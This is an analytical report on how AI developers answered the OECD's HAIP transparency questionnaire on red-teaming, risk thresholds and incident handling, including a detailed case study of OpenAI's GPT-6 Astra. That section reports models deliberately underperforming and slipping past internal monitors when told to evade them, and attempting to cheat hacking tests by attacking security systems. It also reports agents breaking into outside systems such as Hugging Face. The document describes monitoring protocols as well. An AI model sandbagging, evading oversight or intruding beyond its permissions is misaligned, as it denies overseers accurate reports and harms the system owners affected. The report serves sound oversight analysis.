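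OpenAI came closest to answering. It wrote that findings may lead it to refine instructions, retrain the model or add safeguards to the product, and that they inform "deployment gating decisions", meaning decisions on whether to release. Staff including model developers, product teams and risk reviewers look at the results and rank possible actions by impact, feasibility and fit with the company's risk thresholds. The inclusion of feasibility suggests that OpenAI may put off a fix because it is difficult. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also have safety frameworks under which certain results should trigger extra safeguards.

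| Company | Testers described in 2025 | Figures on testing | What may follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside experts, METR, Apollo, US and UK institutes | More than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o | Retraining, new safeguards, a decision on release |
| Google | Two named in-house red teams, outside groups | Outside groups for Gemini 1.5 worked from one day a week to full-time | Risk mitigation; results inform launch decisions |
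| Microsoft | Independent in-house team for high-risk products, product teams for others | None on the amount of red-teaming | Fixes, ranked by measured risk |
| Salesforce | In-house teams, employees, a few outside testers | 19 internal and two external exercises; biased outputs cut from 69% to 4% | Model improvements or new guardrails |
| Anthropic | Link to its website | Link to its website | Link to its website |

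Anthropic answered questions 1c, 1f and 2b by referring readers to one section of its Transparency Hub. It has updated the hub since the OECD published the report. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which describes how Anthropic assesses risk, now refers to SB 53, a California law that did not exist at the time of publication.

The reports are also vague about who makes the final decision. Google said that a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind reviews safety assessments and test data, and that its decisions "inform releases". That could mean the council can block a release, or that executives consider its view but can overrule it. Salesforce requires approval from its security, ethics and product legal teams, among others, for higher-risk generative AI features. This is closer to a real sign-off, although the company did not explain what happens if one team refuses.

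### The numbers that are missing

Salesforce published the only results in this group that show what testing changed. With a business partner, it reduced the share of biased outputs from 69% to 4%. The company did not describe the test prompts, define bias or explain whether 4% was good enough to launch.

Salesforce also reported that testing before launch had cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in an AI marketing feature. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A fall from 20% to 13% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.13% are both 35% reductions, but customers would see harmful text far more often in the first case.

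The count of 21 exercises was seven months old when the OECD published it. Salesforce gives the same count in a notice for a white paper on its progress towards commitments made to the White House. There is nothing wrong with reusing material to save work, but readers of the white paper learned nothing new from the HAIP report about the amount of red-teaming.

Microsoft left a similar count out of its report. Its AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 across Copilot and other AI models, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The company did report that PyRIT, its free red-teaming tool, had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure the tool's popularity with programmers, but readers of a risk report would have learned more from the number of operations.

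Microsoft reported 67 operations and Salesforce 21 exercises. Such counts would be hard to compare even if every company published them, because an operation might take two people a day or ten people a month. Readers would need the hours worked, the testers' skills and the access they had to judge the effort. Judging the outcome would require knowing how often attacks succeeded, how serious the successes were and how many the company fixed before release. Readers would also need the pass mark, which Salesforce, for example, did not give. It said only that it investigates further when a model scores "below a certain range".

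Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of their tests. A detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, and a single failure rate can mislead. Salesforce pointed out that a toxicity score doesn't show how often a model produces toxic text or how bad the text is, and that a model may do well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data. Microsoft wrote that the science of evaluation is still young and that many benchmarks are poor guides to how models perform in real use.

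These are reasons to publish figures with explanations, but they do not justify leaving out the hours worked or the number of launches that a company postponed after testing. Neither figure would help an attacker. The number of postponed launches would be especially informative, because a company that has never postponed one either builds very safe products or does not let test results delay a launch.

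### The OECD's findings on testing

The OECD's conclusions in its summary of the first 20 reports are mostly favourable. It found that many organisations use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools. Organisations also reported secure test environments and gradual releases. Larger technology firms had more advanced risk evaluation methods and paid more attention to society-wide risks, while others concentrated on particular applications.

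This seems right as a description of what organisations claim, but it is rather general, since "many" could mean eight or 18 of the 20. The finding about larger firms may partly reflect better report writing, as a company with a policy department can describe its evaluations more impressively than a start-up with ten staff.

The OECD's (2025) announcement of the analysis went further, stating that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" methods, including adversarial testing. Organisations may well have described their own methods as improving, but the first round could not establish a change over time because each organisation had reported only once. The OECD will have earlier answers to compare in its next review, although the change of questionnaire will make it difficult to tell whether any apparent improvement comes from the testing or from better questions.

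### Google's claim about published test results

One of Google's answers can be checked against events from the same month. Question 3a asks about publishing test results, including those from red-teaming. Google replied that the details and results of its safety evaluations and red-teaming "can be found in technical reports and model cards", and that it publishes these regularly.

Shortly before, Google had released its most capable model without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, covered the case for Fortune magazine. The dates were as follows:

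- Late March 2025: Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with no model card.
- 2 April: a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming".
- 9 April: Fortune reported that Google had still not published a card.
- 18 April: the OECD published Google's HAIP report. A PDF copy on the OECD's submission site gives the date as 22 April.

Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release. The spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations", the latter being Google's term in its HAIP report for the tests its safety council reviews. Google may therefore have done all the testing it described to the OECD. But for at least two weeks while people were using the new model, outsiders had no model card showing what the tests had found.

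The spokesperson did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the British or American government institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given the British institute access to earlier Gemini models. The HAIP report did not make this clear either, because its only example of government testing concerned Gemini 1.5.

Google did publish technical reports and model cards, as it said in its answer to 3a, and it cited the one for Gemini 1.5 as an example. It did not promise to publish a card on the day of a launch. But a reader would naturally assume that the answer applied to the model Google was then promoting as its best, and for at least part of the preceding month it did not. The missing card may have come out by 18 April, but Google did not mention the delay in its answer.

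Another part of 3a asked how such documents reflect significant new releases. That was the obvious place for Google to mention it, but Google wrote about its annual Responsible AI Progress Reports instead. Anthropic, usually the least forthcoming of the five, was much more definite, saying that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release.

Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI also published late, releasing its Deep Research product weeks before the system card. They quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, who found such failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to publish these reports. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to issue them for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art.

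Version 2.0 deals with part of this problem. In question 15.B, the OECD asks how often organisations update their public documentation, and one of the boxes is "at or before major product releases". Anyone could check that claim by comparing a product's launch date with the date of its model card. But the OECD has also lowered its expectations. In version 1, it asked whether organisations publish the "details and results" of their safety evaluations, whereas the box in version 2.0 requires only a summary and, as with the privacy boxes, an organisation can tick it if it does this for just one product.

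## What the reports say about risk thresholds

A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities also needs a threshold for how much ability is too much, a way to measure whether a model has reached it, a safeguard that applies when one does, and someone with the power to decide. In their 2025 reports, OpenAI and Google named thresholds but left most of these details to their separate safety frameworks. Google has since revised its framework twice. OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026, when one of its models approached the framework's highest level.

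### From "unreasonable risks" to thresholds

The OECD did not ask about thresholds in version 1. The closest question was 1a, on how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". A company can answer this fully by listing categories like privacy, bias and security, without saying how bad a problem must be before it delays a launch. The word "unreasonable" implies a limit, but participants in the 2024 pilot had already found the term ambiguous, and each reporting organisation could interpret it differently.

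In version 2.0, the OECD asks about thresholds directly. Under question 1, an organisation can tick a box if it sets extra safety measures for particular dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under question 1A, every reporter must explain in open text how it defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless it adequately reduces them.

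Organizations without formal thresholds may describe their policies, decision criteria or governance processes instead. This is reasonable, because a metro operator that buys a chatbot has little use for a biological weapons threshold, but almost any description of a risk committee would qualify. A footnote also allows two different kinds of threshold, one based on what a model can do and the other on the scale, impact and reversibility of the harm. Two companies could therefore both answer question 1A well without giving comparable answers.

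The OECD provides a field in 1A for naming tools and metrics, but does not ask how an organisation measures whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2.A it asks who has the authority to deploy a model, without mentioning thresholds. Readers have to combine the two answers without knowing whether they describe the same process. One of the boxes in question 2 covers automatic alerts "when risk thresholds are breached", but this concerns the monitoring of live systems, where a threshold might be a sudden rise in suspicious requests.

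### Three kinds of threshold

A capability threshold depends only on what a model can do.

A severity-and-likelihood score combines how bad a harm would be with how probable it is. One common method rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. The company then decides what score it will tolerate. The score depends on the product and its users as well as on the model.

An AI system's legal risk class depends mostly on what people use it for. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and leaves many others largely unregulated. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and presumes that one poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

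These schemes can give very different results for the same model. For example, a model might be able to coach a person with no hacking experience through a break-in at an ordinary company's network. It would rely on known security flaws, since it cannot find new ones, and the novice would have to carry out each step.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model's cyber capability is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework gives two ways of doing so: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The imagined model does neither. But lack of skill is arguably a bottleneck too, so OpenAI could rate the model either way. (For biological and chemical weapons, the High level explicitly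 covers help for novices.)

If OpenAI rated the model High, the model would need strong security and safeguards against misuse before release. It would also need safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI could continue developing a model with this rating.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Helping with break-ins at ordinary companies probably wouldn't be enough, unless the same help also worked against hospitals or power grids. If a model did reach the level, Google would have to protect its weights better. Before releasing it externally, Google would also have to write and internally approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

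The model might not have crossed any capability threshold at Anthropic. In the August 2025 edition of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) listed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. It included cybersecurity among the other areas it would "study and assess". Anthropic would have tested the model's hacking ability, but the result would not have triggered any preset safeguard.

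All three companies could tick the OECD's box for capability thresholds, and all three would be right to.

A severity-and-likelihood score, which multiplies the two ratings, would give another answer. Suppose a company rates the likelihood of misuse at 4 and the damage at 3, and accepts scores of up to 8. The imagined model scores 12, so the company has to act. It restricts sales to vetted security firms, which lowers the likelihood to 2 and the score to 6. The model now passes, although it is as good at hacking as before. This may be the right decision, since vetted customers are less likely to misuse the model, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement behind each number.

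Under the AI Act, the model's hacking ability would have little effect on the risk class of most products built with it. A system that an employer used to rank job applicants would be high-risk, while a programming assistant based on the same model probably would not be. If training the model took more computing than the Act's limit, the developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks. A smaller model with the same hacking ability could stay under the limit.

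### What the reporters answered

OpenAI gave the clearest rule in its answer to question 1a. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it deploys a model that scores High or further develops one that scores Critical. The answer does not define High or Critical for any type of risk, so readers cannot tell whether a given model would reach either level.

The same answer also describes a company-wide framework for compliance, security, reputational and operational risks. OpenAI rates these by likelihood and by their potential impact on users, the public and the company. It then sorts them into acceptable risks, those that need mitigation, and unacceptable ones that require "redesign, escalation, or avoidance". The answer gives no figures for the boundaries between these categories.

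Both schemes cover help with cyberattacks, but OpenAI did not explain what happens if a model's capability is High and the company-wide score is within tolerance. Ideally, the stricter result would apply. The company warned under question 1e that "what is acceptable in one product setting may be high-risk in another". That is a good reason to consider context, but it also means that two products with the same score may not be equally safe.

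Google based its answer on Critical Capability Levels, the points in a model's capabilities at which it could cause severe harm unless the company acts. Google mentioned one set of levels for misuse and another for deceptive alignment, roughly the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It did not list the levels or say what a model would have to do to reach one.

Google gave more information about timing. Its "early warning evaluations" use an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. There has to be a gap between the two because a model can improve between tests. If the dangerous level were a score of 80 and models gained up to 15 points between tests, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. Google wrote that it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. It didn't report the size of the gap or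 the time between tests.

Anthropic's report refers readers to other documents and does not itself state any thresholds. For question 1a, Anthropic points to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub. In its answers on governance, it also points to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and adds that all staff learn about the policy when they join.

Salesforce, which is not a frontier developer, had something like a threshold: a rule that low test scores are investigated. This is the opposite of a capability threshold, where the concern is a high score.

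| Company | Level in the 2025 report | Measurement | Safeguard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, without definitions | Capability tests and scorecards | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Several teams review the results |
| Google | Critical Capability Levels, without a list | Early warning tests with an alert threshold | Protection of weights, misuse filters, monitoring | A safety council whose decisions "inform releases" |
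| Anthropic | Link to its website | Link to its website | Link to its website | Link to its website |
| Salesforce | A score "below a certain range" | Measures such as bias and privacy | Red-teaming, then fixes | Security, ethics and legal teams, for higher-risk features |

None of the four developers gave a number for a level. OpenAI and Google could defend this, since the ability to help build a weapon is hard to reduce to one score, but both could have copied a one-sentence definition from their own frameworks. Salesforce's omission is harder to defend because it referred to a range, which consists of numbers.

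Smaller developers may have little to report about risk thresholds. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD found that these developers concentrate on specific risks and share information in contracts with clients. A client may therefore know what error rate its supplier has promised, while the public report gives only a general description.

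### Which framework OpenAI described

OpenAI's report and the second version of its Preparedness Framework are both dated 15 April 2025. The report's answer to question 1a does not give a version number, so the only way to tell which version it describes is to compare the wording.

The main rule in the HAIP report comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company can deploy a model with High capability if its safeguards are good enough. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it carried out the work.

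Other parts of the report are out of date. It mentions a scorecard of "post-mitigation risk", but according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company had replaced its scorecard with Capabilities Reports. It also lists "model autonomy" among the risks covered by the framework, but the new version splits up that category and closely tracks only one part, AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI probably drafted its answers before it finished the revision and later updated only some of them.

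The mistake is minor, but it could have sent readers looking for a scorecard that OpenAI had just retired. A version number in the report would have prevented this, and the OECD could easily ask for one.

### Why the developers keep revising

OpenAI gave several reasons for the 2025 revision. Stronger models would soon need safeguards that take longer to plan, more frequent releases required automated tests, and the company had learned from more than a year of using the first version. In that version, OpenAI had called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

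The revision made some thresholds easier to reach and removed others. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical cyber capability was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, which hardly any model could ever do. The 2025 wording is "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could plausibly meet. This change made the framework stricter because the strongest safeguards now apply earlier.

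OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google does have a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which would cover political manipulation, although it calls this threshold exploratory.

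OpenAI also added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the competitor's release, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain better than the competitor's. Google likewise considers what other public models can do when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This makes some sense, because restraint by one company achieves less once the same ability is available elsewhere, but it also means that the safeguards in a company's report may depend on what its least careful competitor does.

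Google revised its framework in September 2025 and again on 17 April 2026, both within a year of its HAIP report. The 2026 version, 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google introduced them because some risks may appear before a model reaches a Critical level. So far they cover weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to evade human control, but not cyberattacks.

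Version 3.1 also merges misalignment with AI research into one category. The deceptive alignment levels that Google described to the OECD in 2025 no longer exist under that name. The nearest equivalent is a Tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warnings and stronger security. It is less positive about the definitions, and points out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The new governance section is a single paragraph that does not specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree, so a reader who turns from the HAIP report to the full framework would still not learn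 who makes the decision.

For misuse, Google's framework requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development. The company must still secure the model's weights. OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well if a model has Critical capability. Both companies use "Critical" for a dangerous level of capability, but the term has different consequences at each.

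Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The GovAI reviewer mentions two of Anthropic's more recent commitments, to publish Risk Reports on its models and to seek outside review of them under certain conditions. Both would give readers the company's reasoning about a particular model, which a threshold alone cannot provide.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, deals with new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. The GovAI reviewer thought the separation unnecessary. Having two frameworks makes the OECD's question 1A harder to answer briefly, because OpenAI could truthfully describe either one.

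### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI's models moved up the cyber scale quickly. In December 2025, the company was planning as though new models could reach High, according to a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High, and six months later it had one that might be Critical.

The main dates were as follows:

- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model.
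- 18 August: it reported that its largest planned training run was on hold and that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.
- 28 August: it restarted the large run.
- 1 September: it announced that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get this rating.
- 3 September: it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

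OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

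This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is less clear which route led to Astra's rating, because the first route requires "many" systems and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. The company based its conclusion on the whole investigation, which the framework allows. Given the doubt, it was right to choose the higher rating, but another company could have chosen the lower rating, High, based on the same results.

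### What the rating triggered

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of models with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new version, noted at the time that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

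The 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out on 7 August. OpenAI was still working on a replacement on 18 August, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. By 18 August some training and testing of Astra met the requirements and could go ahead, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

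OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation required for the work it covers.

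The best-known measure, a two-week pause in some training, is harder to attribute to the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it paused to secure its training systems after another of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development*, it gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company might have paused even if Astra had been an ordinary model.

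Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI had specified its safeguards by then and had no need to halt. If it applied from 7 August, when the company could not rule out Critical, allowing some training to continue looks more doubtful. The framework covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, but it requires only "additional safeguards" for them, which OpenAI added. The company probably complied with the framework's wording, though many people who read "halt further development" would have expected a more complete stop.

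Before release, OpenAI also had to show that the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

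These are real improvements, but *Path to Astra* does not give the refusal rate OpenAI required before releasing the model. Under the framework, staff are meant to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so the company should have such a figure. Without it, outsiders can see that 91.5% is better than 59% but not whether it is enough. Other safeguards, such as filters outside the model, would catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

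However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Those monitors are one of OpenAI's main protections during development. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

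OpenAI made the final judgement itself. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the rating, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the underlying work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

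### Could a reader have foreseen it?

In its 2025 report, OpenAI gave its basic rule that a Critical model needs adequate safeguards before development continues, and said that it tested for cyber capabilities. In August 2026, someone who had read only that report could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would tighten security and hold back some of its work on Astra.

They could not have predicted much else. The answer to 1a does not define Critical for cyberattacks or mention that OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. It also discusses Critical only in connection with further development. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that it might be Critical, but a reader of the answer could easily have concluded that such a model would stay unreleased for a long time.

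They would have learned much more from the full Preparedness Framework, which was public on the same day as the report and contains the definitions, the instruction to halt and the chain of decision-makers. It also makes clear that OpenAI may deploy a Critical model once the safeguards are sufficient. But nobody could have worked out from it how long the delay would last, because "sufficiently minimize" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI decides when it has been achieved.

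OpenAI's plans for the next version may make such predictions harder still. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching levels that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI wants the new version to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is organised this way, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

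A good argument for protecting every powerful model throughout its development is that a company may discover too late that one has crossed a risk threshold. But a threshold at least lets outsiders ask whether a model has reached it and whether the company then did what it promised. If OpenAI comes to rely more on continuous safeguards, its next answer to question 1A will need to explain what would make it stop.

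## What the reports say about incidents

Incident handling is what a company does when its tests and thresholds fail to keep an AI system from doing harm. In their 2025 reports, five large developers described many ways to send them a bug report or a complaint, but said much less about what happens afterwards. None gave a deadline for telling anyone about an incident, and only Microsoft described a real incident in any detail.

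The five are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which reported in April 2025, and Amazon, which reported in October 2025. OpenAI's answers have been tested the most, because in 2026 its agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Little of what happened afterwards contradicted those answers, mainly because they contained few commitments.

### The steps and the questions

To handle an incident, a company first has to notice it, then record what happened and pass the matter to people senior enough to act. It then tells the authorities, anyone affected and other developers who may have the same problem, and finally the public. A delay at one step delays all the later ones.

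| Step | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an incident | 1d, 1e | 2.B, 3, 13 |
| Recording it | 4d | 23 |
| Passing it to people who can act | 2h | 13, 23.A |
| Telling authorities, peers and those affected | 4e, 4f | 3 to 3D |
| Telling the public | 4f | 3C, 3D |

All five companies answered yes to 1d, the OECD's yes-or-no question about using incident reports, including those of other organisations. A company could truthfully answer yes even if its staff only read news stories about rival chatbots. Only Google explained its answer, and it had to do so in the box for further comments at the end of the section.

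In version 2.0, the OECD replaces this with a question under 2.B and requires every reporter to describe in its own words how it uses incident reports to spot new problems, update its risk assessments and trigger corrections.

Question 3 is less successful. It asks whether an organisation can receive reports of incidents from third parties, share them, or both. A follow-up, 3A, lists 12 groups, such as users, researchers and public authorities, and asks whether the organisation's "reporting mechanisms" are open to each group always or only when relevant. But 3A does not separate sending reports from receiving them. A tick beside "public authorities" could mean that the company reports incidents to the government or that it accepts reports from officials. To find out which, readers have to check 3B and 3D, where organisations explain who gets access and what kind of information they share.

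Neither version includes a question about how many incidents an organisation has had, or a request to list them. An organisation can therefore answer every question about incidents without revealing whether it has had one.

### How outsiders can report a problem

OpenAI gave the most practical answer to 1e. It has a vulnerability disclosure policy (rules for outsiders who find a security flaw), a bug bounty run through the company Bugcrowd, and a form for users to report unexpected or unwanted model behaviour. The form fills a gap because bug bounties were designed for conventional security flaws, and a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice even when it is working as its engineers built it.

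Google has paid outsiders for reporting flaws since November 2010 and recently changed the rules to make clear that problems in its AI products qualify. It also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and a security team monitors its products and infrastructure around the clock.

Microsoft requires product teams to build feedback channels into their products. Security researchers can use a dedicated portal, and employees can raise concerns anonymously. None of the other four developers mentioned an anonymous channel in their answers on incidents. Such a channel is useful because staff are often the first to notice a problem and have the most to lose by reporting it.

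Anthropic answered most of the incident questions by pointing to its Transparency Hub, as it had done for testing and thresholds. According to Anthropic, the hub's section on monitoring after release describes a disclosure policy with a form for reporting security flaws. A PDF copy from Anthropic also describes a private bug bounty, open only to people the company invites.

Amazon also listed bug bounties and disclosure programmes. It wrote that its automated systems detect and mitigate "millions of threats each day", but this figure covers cyber threats to Amazon in general and does not measure how often its AI models cause problems.

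All five therefore have some version of the same arrangements, but they differ in who can use them. Almost anybody can fill in OpenAI's feedback form, but Amazon's bounty for its Nova models is for selected researchers and academic teams, according to CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program*. Open and restricted bounties would both get a tick for "paid rewards" in question 4 of version 2.0, although reporting organisations must also give links or details, or write "not applicable".

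These channels work best when the person harmed is using the company's product or looking for flaws in it. They work much less well when an AI agent damages a stranger's computer, because the owner may see only an intrusion and have no reason to visit an AI company's website.

### What the companies record

Question 4d asks whether an organisation documents the steps it takes to deal with incidents. OpenAI listed logs of its initial assessment and investigation, root-cause reviews, and notes on lessons learned, which it shares with the relevant teams. It keeps the records for internal audits and as evidence for outside security certification. The answer covers "significant reported incidents", but OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an incident significant.

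Microsoft's answer is the most informative of the five. After each incident, it holds a review and sorts the necessary repairs by severity, which determines whether they have a short, medium or long deadline. A dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs to completion, and senior executives see the reviews. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it also opens "companion cases" for its other services that use similar models. Other companies could copy this practice fairly easily, and the OECD hoped the reports would spread practices like it.

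Even Microsoft's answer leaves unclear whether it reviews every incident. Under 4d, the company wrote that it holds a review at the end of "each incident", but under 1e it wrote that it "typically" does so. The difference matters because the incidents a company would rather not review may be the most important ones.

Google answered yes and then described assessments after launch, "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities" and central repositories that track where models and data came from. It had already used the sentence about mature capabilities twice in the first section. It didn't say what it records after an incident. Amazon wrote that it has procedures for assessing and escalating reports but didn't describe them. It also wrote that its teams share what they learn about abuse.

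### Who decides, and how quickly

None of the five reports contains an escalation rule, which sets out which incidents staff must report upwards, to whom and by when. For example, such a rule might require a company's security staff to tell the chief executive within 24 hours if one of the company's models enters somebody else's system.

Microsoft came closest to giving a severity threshold. It assigns a flaw to a product team if it meets the company's "triage bar", and it uses a separate "AI bug bar" to sort concerns that reach its security centre. Microsoft doesn't say how serious a problem must be to meet either bar. In its answer to question 2h, OpenAI wrote that it enters risks in a register and gives each one an accountable owner. It also listed the teams that may take part in a response, from research to communications, but didn't say which team is in charge.

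Seven months later, OpenAI gave some more detail elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with "escalation thresholds", response leads and staff on call. The quoted passage does not give the thresholds. The institute found no Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. It did find a passage in Google's safety framework about notifying governments, but this applies when Google reaches a certain conclusion about a model, rather than when something goes wrong.

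The OECD made a small improvement in version 2.0. Under 23.A, reporters "may indicate" whether and how they define thresholds for escalating to senior leaders or outsiders. Because this is optional, companies with clear rules will probably describe them and the others will skip this part. Question 12 has a box for "defined escalation criteria", but the box concerns vulnerabilities, and a company can tick it without stating the criteria.

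Companies can publish rules of this kind. OpenAI, for example, has published 30-minute targets for handling alerts about its agents, but they apply only to its own staff. A matching deadline for telling the owner of a system that an agent had entered it would be just as easy to publish, but harder to meet.

### Sharing among developers

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all reported signing an information-sharing agreement with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that the agreement covers "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI", and Google and Microsoft described it in almost the same words. Google mentioned the agreement at least four times.

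Developers have good reasons for such an agreement. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, and Microsoft reported that attackers exploit differences between products' safety systems. Competitors would also be reluctant to share this kind of information without an agreement on how to treat it.

The three companies left out most of what a reader would need to judge the sharing arrangement. They did not explain whether members have to share, how quickly they do so, or whether anyone had yet shared anything. Their descriptions also do not mention incidents. An incident usually reveals a vulnerability, but a member could report the vulnerability without telling the others that a person or its own model had already exploited it.

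Amazon described the Forum as a place to share findings but did not mention the agreement. OpenAI did not mention the agreement in its answers on incidents either, and wrote more vaguely about sharing information with "industry groups". OpenAI may well have signed the agreement, but this is unclear from its report.

The agreement also does not include governments, so a government whose website an AI agent has broken into will learn about the break-in only if a developer decides to tell it. Microsoft wrote that it discloses incidents to government agencies "when required", and OpenAI made a similar statement about regulators.

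### Real incidents in the reports

As an example of a real incident, Microsoft describes an international criminal group that collected customers' login details exposed on public websites and used them to get into generative AI services. The group altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for producing harmful and illegal content. Microsoft cut off the group's access, sued its members and obtained a court order to seize one of their websites. In February 2025 it named four of the main developers of the group's tools.

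This is a good account of an incident, with a cause, a response and an outcome. But the court had unsealed the complaint in January, three months before the report came out, so the main facts were already public. The case also reflects well on Microsoft, which appears as the company that caught the criminals.

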